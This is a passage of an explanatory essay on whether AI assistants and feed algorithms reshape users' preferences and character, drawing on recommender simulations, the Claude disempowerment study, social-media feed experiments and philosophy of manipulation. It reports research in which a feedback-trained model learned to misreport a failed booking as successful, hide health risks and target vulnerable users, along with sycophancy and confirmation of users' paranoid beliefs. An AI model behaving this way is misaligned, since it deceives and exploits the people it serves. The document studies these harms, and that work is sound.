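| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender looks best if we count only what users wanted at the time. But judged by users' initial preferences, the content they chose had slightly negative value. The ordinary one-step recommender less strongly pushed users towards the same kind of content. The penalty prevented most of the long-horizon recommender's harm but somewhat reduced engagement. It also raised all three of the one-step recommender's scores.

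Training with the penalty gave the three scores equal weight. If we do the same for Ruth and assume her preferences would not have changed on their own, candour totals 7.0 + 7.0 + 7.0 = 21.0 and flattery totals 8.7 + 6.0 + 6.0 = 20.7, so candour is only slightly ahead. If one flattering session raised her approval of flattery to 0.95 instead of 0.9, flattery would be ahead by 21.15 to 21.0. The penalty works only if someone chooses suitable weights, which means deciding how much Ruth's earlier preferences should count.

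These results also come from a simulation that the researchers designed to reward manipulation. They acknowledge that real people's preferences probably change in more complex ways, and that the preferences they model are closer to momentary inclinations than to long-term preferences. *Constructive Alignment* separates short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict with one another. A model that treats these as one set of preferences can't show whether a recommender has changed someone's character or only what they feel like clicking on.

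### Why one-step training can still favour flattery

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic ChatGPT update in April 2025 and wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is consistent with Ruth's example, even though the one-step learner there was the candid one. It was candid only because Ruth initially preferred candour. If she had approved of flattery with probability 0.75, it would have flattered her from the first session, with no need to change her.

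Many people seem to start with such a preference. In the experiments described earlier, participants rated affirming chatbots more highly and more often chose to keep talking to a sycophantic one. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher approval to real conversations that risked disempowering them.

According to OpenAI's longer account, user approval affected the update twice. First, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Then the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before the release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were a poor check because the model had learned to please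 users.

A reply can also influence its own rating, because people rate it after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training on human ratings therefore resembles letting a person's final self judge. A confident tone, flattery or an omitted fact can make a rater think better of the reply within a single step. If Bob rates the reply after being converted, the system is rewarded for converting him even when it looks only one step ahead.

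Ratings from earlier versions can mislead a one-step learner too. Suppose the developer tries a flattering version for ten sessions with one user. Flattery earns an average of 8.7/10 = 0.87 per session, against 0.70 for candour. Although each rating concerns only one reply, the first flattering reply had already changed the user who rated the other nine. The same could happen across many users. If a share p of them have already come to like flattery, its average approval is 0.6 + 0.3p, which exceeds 0.7 once p is above one-third. A one-step learner that can't tell users apart would then flatter everyone, including those who still prefer candour.

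In its first statement, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if flattery eventually disappoints people. Carroll and colleagues compare this to clickbait, which gets clicks today but loses a website its readers' trust later. If Ruth lost a grant after three flattering sessions and then approved of only 40% of replies, constant flattery would earn a total approval of 0.6 + 1.8 + 2.8 = 5.2, compared with 7.0 for candour. But if she grows fonder of flattery instead, her long-term satisfaction rises, and counting approval over a longer period makes the problem worse.

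### Language models trained on simulated ratings

The recommenders in these simulations could only choose from existing items, whereas an assistant writes its own replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

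When simulated users wanted support for drug use or violence, the model learned to encourage them. When a flight booking failed, it learned to report success, because users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what had happened. When users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings.

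The smoking case comes closest to changing a user, but Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. In the other cases, the model mostly exploited what users already wanted or could not check. All the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, too short for a slow change in the user to improve the ratings. They therefore show that short-term ratings alone can produce serious manipulation.

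The researchers then gave only some of the simulated users traits that made them vulnerable, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from what they wrote and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. In Ruth's example, too, a one-step learner that could recognise users who had come to like flattery would flatter them and stay candid with the rest.

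Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Extra safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users probably rewarded bad advice more consistently than real people would, so the experiments are better evidence of what training can produce than of what commercial assistants now do.

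### Spirals between choice and exposure

A system can help change someone even without long-horizon training. According to the *reinforcing spirals* account of media effects, which Li and colleagues apply to AI assistants, people choose content partly because of their existing interests. What they see then affects those interests, and so what they choose next. A feed that shows people more of what they clicked on yesterday can strengthen this process even if it only predicts the next click.

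Such spirals can level off. Suppose a video raises Ruth's interest in marathon running by 4 points, and each increase leads her to watch enough extra videos to raise it further by half that amount. Her interest rises by 4, then 2, then 1, and so on, levelling off 8 points above its starting point. It would keep growing only if each increase led to another at least as large. A busy week at work or a friend who prefers swimming can also interrupt the process.

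Li and colleagues conclude that repeatedly choosing the same thing doesn't prove a fixed preference. If Ruth asks for reassurance about her friend every evening, she may have wanted it all along, or the earlier replies may have taught her to ask. A developer who sees only her messages can't tell which, and training on her ratings treats both cases the same.

### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

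Social media feeds are the closest large-scale test, because platforms have long ranked posts by how likely people are to engage with them. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw noticeably different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. A related experiment that varied how much content people saw from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

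These results count against the idea that ranking changes people's politics quickly and continuously. However, if the ranked feed had already changed its users, removing it for a few months might not change them back. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on X, formerly Twitter, where some people still used a chronological feed. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks.

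The table shows the effects in percentage points. All the effects of switching the algorithm off are small enough to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priority given to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack of a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
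| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switching it on nor switching it off clearly changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while political identity may take much longer.

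Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two columns to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some began to follow those activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was gone. This fits the spirals account well, because a choice the system encouraged later affected what people saw.

But the people who switched the algorithm on differed from those who switched it off. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and they may have been easier to influence for other reasons. Facebook and Instagram also differ from X, so the Meta result may have a different explanation. Ranking may have had little political effect on those platforms.

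The X experiment does not show whether the change in opinions was a side effect. Switching the algorithm on also increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but people may have used X more because the posts were livelier rather than because their opinions had changed. To show user tampering, researchers would need evidence that people with the new opinions engaged more and that the algorithm chose different posts for this reason. The gain in engagement may also vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study, estimates that a chronological feed would reduce retweets on average but increase engagement in about a third of months.

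In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a week-long experiment on the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. Their browser extension moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. It left the rest of the content in these feeds largely unchanged. The remaining participants saw their usual feeds.

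People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes. The confidence intervals for both estimates only narrowly exclude zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so the changes may not have lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were using the feed but not in the final survey.

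The extra hostile posts did not clearly increase the time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. A large increase is therefore unlikely, though the study could have missed a small one. If people don't engage more when they are more hostile, training a system on engagement does little to reward it for making them hostile. However, political posts got more engagement than other posts, and about a third of the political posts people saw were hostile. A feed that promotes politics to get more clicks could therefore make people colder towards the other party as a side effect.

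## What real conversations show, and how to measure change in users

Most of the studies described so far were experiments, in which researchers chose the chatbot and often the topic. Sharma and colleagues examined how people use an assistant when nobody is directing them, using a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that the assistant could lead users away from the facts or from their own values.

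### What the researchers looked for

Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade the person that the forest is only scrubland, although endangered species live there. It might get the facts right but pressure the person into putting economic needs above wildlife, against their own convictions. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest, but run short of time and submit a public comment written by the assistant that doesn't express their view. Sharma and colleagues call all of these outcomes *disempowerment*.

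Ruth's quarrel with her friend could lead to each of them. If Claude told Ruth that her friend was definitely punishing her, it would present a guess about someone else's mind as a fact, which could distort Ruth's beliefs. If she asked whether she was a bad person and took Claude's answer as final, she would be leaving a value judgement to Claude. If Claude wrote her message to the friend and she sent it unchanged, she would be leaving to Claude an action that ought to express her own values.

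A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's potential to disempower a patient by controlling access to medicines and shaping how the patient understands their own health. A good doctor uses this position in the patient's interest. Similarly, Ruth might send Claude's message because it says exactly what she meant. The researchers counted disempowerment as *actualised* only when the conversation contained some evidence of it, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

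The researchers did not count it as a value judgement if Claude only agreed with one that the user had already expressed. If Ruth wrote that she had done nothing wrong and Claude agreed, the conversation would not count. The study may therefore miss much of the everyday agreement that Cheng and colleagues tested.

### How Claude rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations through an Anthropic tool called Clio. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one none, mild, moderate or severe in every category. It also described what happened in the conversations, and software grouped similar descriptions. The researchers saw only the totals and a summary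 of each group.

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations, which users had shared with Anthropic as feedback. Opus gave the same rating as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This is good enough to find broad patterns but not to count rare events precisely. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check of 50 conversations could easily miss an error rate that low. In a separate test, the first step also wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe.

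Anthropic was studying its own product, Claude. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, and its models rated the conversations. The findings are not flattering, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but outsiders cannot check the conversations. The researchers published their instructions to the models, so other companies could run the same analysis on their assistants.

### How often and about what

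The table gives approximate rates from the summary that Anthropic published alongside the paper.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements handed over | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value-laden actions handed over | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Handing over actions was the most common pattern at the mild and moderate levels but the least common at the severe level. This may be partly because the definition of a severe case required a user to hand over many decisions in different areas of life, and few people discuss that many decisions in one conversation.

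The rate of moderate or severe potential varied widely by subject. It was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle according to the paper, or 9.5% according to Anthropic's description of the chart. It was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually confirmed what the user already thought and seldom invented facts. Some users believed that relatives or government agencies were following them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof. These conversations tended to escalate, with each confirmation leading to a larger claim. When users left value judgements to Claude, they most often asked about the character of people in their lives, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one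 side. When users left actions to Claude, it typically wrote complete messages for them, sometimes with advice on how many hours to wait before sending. In all three categories, users usually asked for what they got and rarely objected to it.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for four *amplifying factors*, conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. The more severe each factor was, the more often the conversation also had potential for disempowerment.

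That link doesn't prove that vulnerability or attachment causes the problem. Opus rated the problem and these factors from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed worrying in one respect may have got worse ratings in the other. It also mistakenly counted some users as deferring to Claude when they had told Claude to call *them* "Master".

### Signs of actual harm

In 0.048% of conversations (about 720), Opus found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018% (about 270), it found signs that users had taken actions that did not fit their values. It found no such signs for value judgements.

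Many of the users who had acted against their values had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had written or helped to write. Some regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them.

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never go back to the conversation to say so. But regret is an imperfect sign of disempowerment. Ruth might regret an honest message that expressed her values because her friend replied angrily. And if an assistant had gradually changed her values, she might have no regrets, because she would judge the message by her new standards.

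### Approval and the rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the analysis of earlier months used 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that period, most sharply from around June 2025.

The rise has several possible explanations. It followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but took place over several months, so the new models cannot be the whole explanation. Personal subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to rate conversations.

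Better models could also have raised the share of worrying conversations without raising their number. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 are complaints about simple failures, such as broken code. If a better model halves those complaints, 850 rated conversations remain, and the worrying share rises from 3.0% to 3.5%. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which is another reason not to assume that Claude got worse.

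In all three categories, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Timing may explain part of the difference. Approval of all rated conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with moderate or severe potential were more common in the later months, so their approval would have been above average even if users rated them like any others. However, timing could explain at most about 4 percentage points of the gap, because average approval over the whole period was 79.8% and no month exceeded 83.7%.

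Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, which is unsurprising because regret was one of those signs. Users who had acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A developer who waited for users to see the results would therefore learn about some bad advice, but not about bad advice that they still believed.

The researchers also tested whether a *preference model* (or reward model), which scores replies during training, favours disempowering replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The replies the preference model scored highest were about as disempowering as the rest. This model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, therefore did not favour disempowerment as users seem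 to, but it did little to discourage it either. The test could have missed a small preference in either direction, because the conversations were unusual and the model that judged the replies for disempowerment was inconsistent.

### What people report about their own lives

People's own accounts are much more positive. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,025 Americans, 79% reported that AI had a positive influence on their life overall, 64% on their work, and 67% on their personal life. About 4% reported a negative influence in each case.

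This doesn't contradict the Claude study, which counted conversations rather than people. Suppose each user has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, and 1 in 1,300 conversations carries a severe risk of distorting beliefs. If those conversations were spread evenly, about a third of users would have at least one in a year. If the same few people had all of them, fewer than 1 user in 1,000 would be affected. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which is closer to the truth, because they did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

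For the same reason, they could not find out whether anyone's character had changed. A man who asks Claude to write every message to his girlfriend may have lost confidence in his own words by doing so for months, or he may have lacked it all along and used to ask his brother for help. To tell the difference, the researchers would need to know how he behaved before he used Claude and how similar people behave without it.

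Respondents to the survey may report a positive influence because AI saves them an hour a day, which has little to do with character. They may also overlook changes in themselves, as most people did in the experiment where their self-descriptions moved closer to GPT-4o's.

MIT also compares people's answers with the Harvard Flourishing Index, a set of questions about how well a person's life is going, including some on character. The project page, MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing*, describes a pilot survey that relates different kinds of AI use to such measures. A survey at one point in time cannot show what came first. If people who use AI for advice score lower on character, the advice may have affected them, or people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask for it.

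### A study that could detect a changed character

Few studies compare people who use chatbots with people who don't, as Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) point out in *Optimising for Flourishing*. They add that questions about loneliness can miss a slower change. Someone who sees less of other people may not feel lonely at first but may gradually get worse at forming relationships.

To test whether discussing personal problems with an AI assistant makes people slower to apologise, researchers could recruit adults who seldom use AI this way and randomly assign them to six months with either an ordinary assistant or no AI. A third group could use an assistant that avoids taking sides, which would help separate the effect of constant agreement from the effect of using an assistant at all.

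It would be hard to keep the second group away from AI. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 for their trial. Among those who were asked to give up AI for two weeks and completed the final survey, 19% used it at least once, despite the bonus for abstaining. Researchers could take AI away from regular users, as Zhao and colleagues did, but that would only show what happens when people stop using it.

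The researchers would test everyone before and after the six months. Both groups would then go without AI for three months, with further tests after one month and after three. The wait matters because people who have just lost an assistant may be irritable for a few days, and other effects may take time to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks felt no more competent or independent than the comparison group when the two weeks ended, but they did two weeks later (β = 0.18 for both).

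The tests should include situations that participants have never discussed with the assistant. For example, a participant could work on a puzzle with a stranger. The instructions would lead the participant to make a mistake that costs the stranger a small payment, and the researchers would record whether the participant apologises or offers to share their own payment. Participants would have to agree in advance that some situations might be staged, and the researchers would explain each one afterwards.

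Two friends or relatives of each participant would also answer questions before, during and after the trial. "Has she apologised to you after a disagreement this month?" is better than "Is she humble?" because it is about something the friend has seen. Friends can notice changes that the participant misses, and their standards do not shift just because the participant's do. But they might guess who has been using AI, so the staged situations would be a useful check on their answers.

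Together, these measures would cover the four tests for a changed disposition if the researchers also gave participants some free choices, such as whether to ring someone they had quarrelled with. The researchers should also choose one main outcome before the trial, to limit the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real effect.

### How many people the study needs

Effects on character are likely to be small. The three-week sycophancy trial found effects of about d = 0.2 on satisfaction with social interactions and on willingness to seek advice from AI. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

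n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real effect. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.2, n = 15.68/0.04 = 392 people per group, or 784 in total. If the true effect were 0.1, the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, each group would need four times as many people, or 1,568.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 people. By the same formula, a trial with that many people in two equal groups has only about a 27% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. A null result would therefore be weak evidence of no effect.

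These numbers refer to people who finish the study. Zhao and colleagues lost 20% of their participants by the end of their trial. Losses over a longer period can be much greater. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, only 439 of 1,182 participants answered the second survey about a year later, a loss of 63%. The table shows how each dropout rate would affect a trial designed to detect d = 0.2.

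| Dropout | People left per group if 392 start | Chance of detecting the effect | People per group who must start to keep that chance at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 392 | 80% | 392 |
| 20% | 314 | 71% | 490 |
| 63% | 145 | 40% | 1,057 |

Testing people before the trial can reduce the number of people needed, because researchers can then adjust for existing differences. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.6, the required number falls by 0.6², or 36%, and 251 people per group would be enough if nobody dropped out.

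Recruiting more people does not help if different kinds of people drop out of each group. Suppose the assistant has no effect, and readiness to apologise averages 5.0 in both groups of 500, with a standard deviation of 1. In each group, 100 stubborn people average 4.0 and the other 400 average 5.25. If half the stubborn people in the no-AI group quit, the average among those who remain is (50 × 4.0 + 400 × 5.25)/450, or 5.11, while the AI group still averages 5.0. The assistant then appears to have made people less willing to apologise by d = 0.11, more than half the effect the study was designed to find.

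Zhao and colleagues' trial also lost more people from one group than from the other, so this is a realistic worry. Friends could help, because they may still answer questions about someone who has quit the trial.

### A trial under way in Oxford

A current University of Oxford project has some of these features. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised trial that follows people over several months as they use language models in different ways. The researchers want to know whether people come to value others less when an AI seems more knowledgeable, more efficient or better at responding to their emotions. They will also test whether an AI that seems female affects how users see women. The project runs from January to December 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute funds it, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile of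 *Dr Florence Enock*, a social psychologist on the project.

The trial's most promising feature is its aim to study whether people help or harm others, as well as what they think of them. Someone who has become less patient with colleagues may not admit it in a survey, but may be less willing to help one. The institute's description does not mention a control group that doesn't use AI, tests after people stop using it, or reports from friends. Without that control group, the researchers could show that one kind of AI use makes people less helpful than another, but not how either compares with using no AI.

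## When influence on a person's character is wrong

A perfect trial could show that an assistant had changed people's character, but not whether anyone had wronged them. People change one another all the time and often want to be changed. Philosophers disagree about which of these influences are acceptable, and two hypothetical cases help compare their answers.

Martin, the treasurer of Ruth's charity, snaps at volunteers who make mistakes on their expense forms. He asks an AI assistant to help him become more patient. It suggests that he wait a minute before replying, and every Friday it asks him what a volunteer who annoyed him that week was trying to do. Six months later he is calmer with the volunteers and with his children.

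Ruth told an AI assistant about a missed birthday, then about a dispute with a neighbour and an argument with a trustee, and each time it took her side. She now assumes that anyone who disagrees with her is at fault. She didn't ask for this change, but she is glad of it because she thinks she used to let people take advantage of her.

No experiment has shown that assistants produce lasting changes like these. If they did, most people would approve of Martin's change and worry about Ruth's. Explaining why is harder, since both are happy with how they changed.

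### Leaving values alone

The simplest rule is that an assistant should leave its users' values as they are. Sharma and colleagues defend a similar rule. They reject training assistants to embody values that someone has judged good in advance, because they think people must discover their values for themselves.

No reply is completely neutral. If Ruth asks whether she owes her friend an apology, the assistant can answer yes or no, give arguments on both sides, or refuse to comment. The arguments have to come in some order, and a refusal leaves Ruth with only her own account of the quarrel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a similar problem in medicine. Some evidence suggests patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate, yet the surgeon has to mention one first.

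Deliberate influence can be harmful even though people can't escape influence altogether. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but this does not entitle him to shove a rival candidate out of the door so that the rival arrives late. Similarly, although a developer will inevitably influence Ruth, it can avoid choosing an influence because it exploits her.

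An assistant could instead try to follow whatever values its user already has. But this might stop people from changing when they have good reason to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore this risk, which it calls *value lock-in*. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps a record of the person's values. The assistant updates the record as the person changes, but it also pulls the person back towards the record. Meanwhile, the person learns from experience which values suit their circumstances, and those circumstances keep changing.

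If we leave out the model's social influences and random changes, the person's values eventually trail behind their circumstances by a steady gap of

v(1 + α/λ)/w

where v is how fast the circumstances change, w is how fast the person learns from them, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ is how fast it updates its record. Suppose v is 1 point a month and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, α is 0 and the gap is 10 points. With α = 0.1 and a slow record (λ = 0.05), the gap is 30 points. If the assistant updates its record ten times as fast, the gap is only 12.

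The numbers in this simple model are invented, so they don't measure how strongly real assistants hold people back. Fitting one's circumstances is also not always good, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a moral duty to resist what their society is becoming. But the model does show that an assistant can still influence a person while following that person's values.

Taken literally, non-interference would also prevent the assistant from helping Martin. Its defenders could reasonably reply that Martin already values patience and has asked for help, but that reply makes his approval the reason the influence is acceptable.

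### Whether the person approves

The best-known account of this kind of approval is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a *first-order desire*. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act.

Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts who all have an irresistible desire for the drug. The unwilling addict hates this desire and wants to act on his wish to abstain instead. The "wanton" addict acts on his strongest desire and doesn't care which one it is. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely, even though he couldn't have stopped himself, because he has made the desire his own.

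Martin was a little like the unwilling addict. He wanted both to snap at people and to be patient, and he wished he would act on the desire to be patient. The assistant helped him do so. Ruth is more like the willing addict, since she often feels an urge to blame other people and is happy to act on it.

Frankfurt was explaining what makes a person's will free, but his account also suggests a test for influence on someone's character. Under this test, the influence is acceptable if the person, on reflection, wants to have the character that results. One advantage is that a developer can apply the test without deciding what good character is.

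The main difficulty is that an influence can make a person approve of it. Frankfurt sets no limits on how people form second-order volitions, and accepts that they may do so carelessly. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells a counterexample to Frankfurt's view by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth has worked for years to become a kind person. One night, psychologists secretly replace her values with those of a cruel man called Chuck. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him. Beth passes Frankfurt's test, but many people think she did not act freely.

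Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that genes, parents and luck shape our character before we have any say, so if we ever act freely, our first free actions come from a character we didn't choose. Cyr therefore thinks Beth can act freely too, though with less control over what she does than someone who has had time to shape their own character.

This defence may succeed as an account of freedom and still do little to show whether the psychologists acted wrongly. Frankfurt later wrote that people are responsible for what they do with a new character even if a manipulator gave it to them. But the manipulator may still have wronged them. Ruth may likewise be to blame for being rude to the trustee, and the developer for helping to make her rude. Beth also lost a character she had spent years building, which a newborn child doesn't have.

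The philosopher John Christman suggested a stricter test in 1991, which considers whether a person would have resisted the change if they had paid attention to how it was happening. Suppose someone shows Ruth all her conversations and explains that the developer trained the assistant on users' ratings. She might be embarrassed and begin to doubt her view of the trustee. If so, her approval had depended on not knowing where her confidence came from. But she might instead conclude that the assistant is a good judge of character. Her new self-righteousness would then be affecting her view of how she acquired it, and the stricter test would have the same weakness as the simple one.

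### How the change came about

Other philosophers put more weight on how a change happened than on whether the person likes it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Persuasion gives people reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to them. Coercion leaves them with only one acceptable option, but they still understand what is happening. Manipulation interferes with how they make up their minds, without their realising it.

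Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation can even lead to a better decision. They imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees that he shouldn't drink. If his friends openly tempt him with the finest martinis, they give him a bad reason to drink, but he knows what they are doing and can resist. If other friends, knowing that he worries about his weight, secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, they manipulate him into the better choice. He would think the decision was his own and might feel used if he found out.

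On this account, the assistant did not manipulate Martin, because he knew what the exercises were for and could refuse any that seemed silly. Ruth's case is less clear. She could read every word the assistant wrote, so in one sense nothing was hidden. But she could not see that it might well have taken her friend's side if her friend had asked first.

Scholars also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists ten ways a man called Irving might get Tonya to do what he wants, including nagging, sulking and making her feel guilty. Tonya would probably notice all three, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that if she sees the pressure and can't resist it, Irving has coerced her, and if she could resist but gives in, she has acted for a bad reason. That keeps their definition consistent, but it doesn't make Irving's behaviour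 any better. A companion app that sulked whenever a user logged off would be objectionable even if the user saw what it was doing.

The encyclopedia also describes a proposal by Radim Belohrad that the influence may be visible as long as the intention behind it is hidden. This handles some of Irving's tactics better, but it is hard to apply to Ruth's assistant, because its developer may have wanted only better ratings and never intended to make anyone self-righteous. The experiments with simulated users showed that training can lead a model to single out vulnerable people without anyone planning it. A definition that requires a plan would miss such cases. We could still hold the developer responsible for negligence, as we would a company that sold a heater without checking it for gas leaks.

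In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. On this account, whether a change is legitimate depends less on the intentions behind it than on how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

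Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. The first finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps going to concerts until he enjoys it. The second joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann considers the first change legitimate and the second illegitimate. The third person had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system kept showing them videos about it. This case falls somewhere in between, because nobody forced them to watch, but they never chose to develop the interest and the system may have made it harder to stop and reflect.

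Ruth most resembles the person using the recommender. She could have closed the app at any time, but each reply gave her less reason to wonder whether she should. Her change is therefore less legitimate than Martin's, but far more legitimate than the cult member's.

People sometimes want to give up the ability to turn back, which is a problem for this account. A person with an alcohol problem might ask a clinic not to let them leave during the first week. Martin might ask the assistant to keep questioning him on days when he is too angry to cooperate. Such arrangements can be reasonable, but they would need some way out if the person's considered view changed.

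Another problem is that a fair process can have a bad result. Martin could read widely, argue with his friends and conclude after much thought that most people deserve contempt. Even if the process was legitimate, his children would have reason to wish it had never happened.

### Whether the person became better

Virtue ethicists judge the resulting character more directly. A *virtue* is a good disposition, such as honesty or patience, that people acquire largely through practice. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the philosopher Shannon Vallor draws on Aristotle, Confucian thought and Buddhism to argue that people need to cultivate certain virtues to live well with new technologies. Her twelve virtues include humility, empathy and flexibility, which she closely relates to patience.

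Vallor has also warned of *moral deskilling*, in which people lose moral skills because technology takes away their chances to practise them. This is why it matters that the assistant left Martin to wait and think about the volunteer himself. If it had rewritten his angry emails, he would have practised very little patience.

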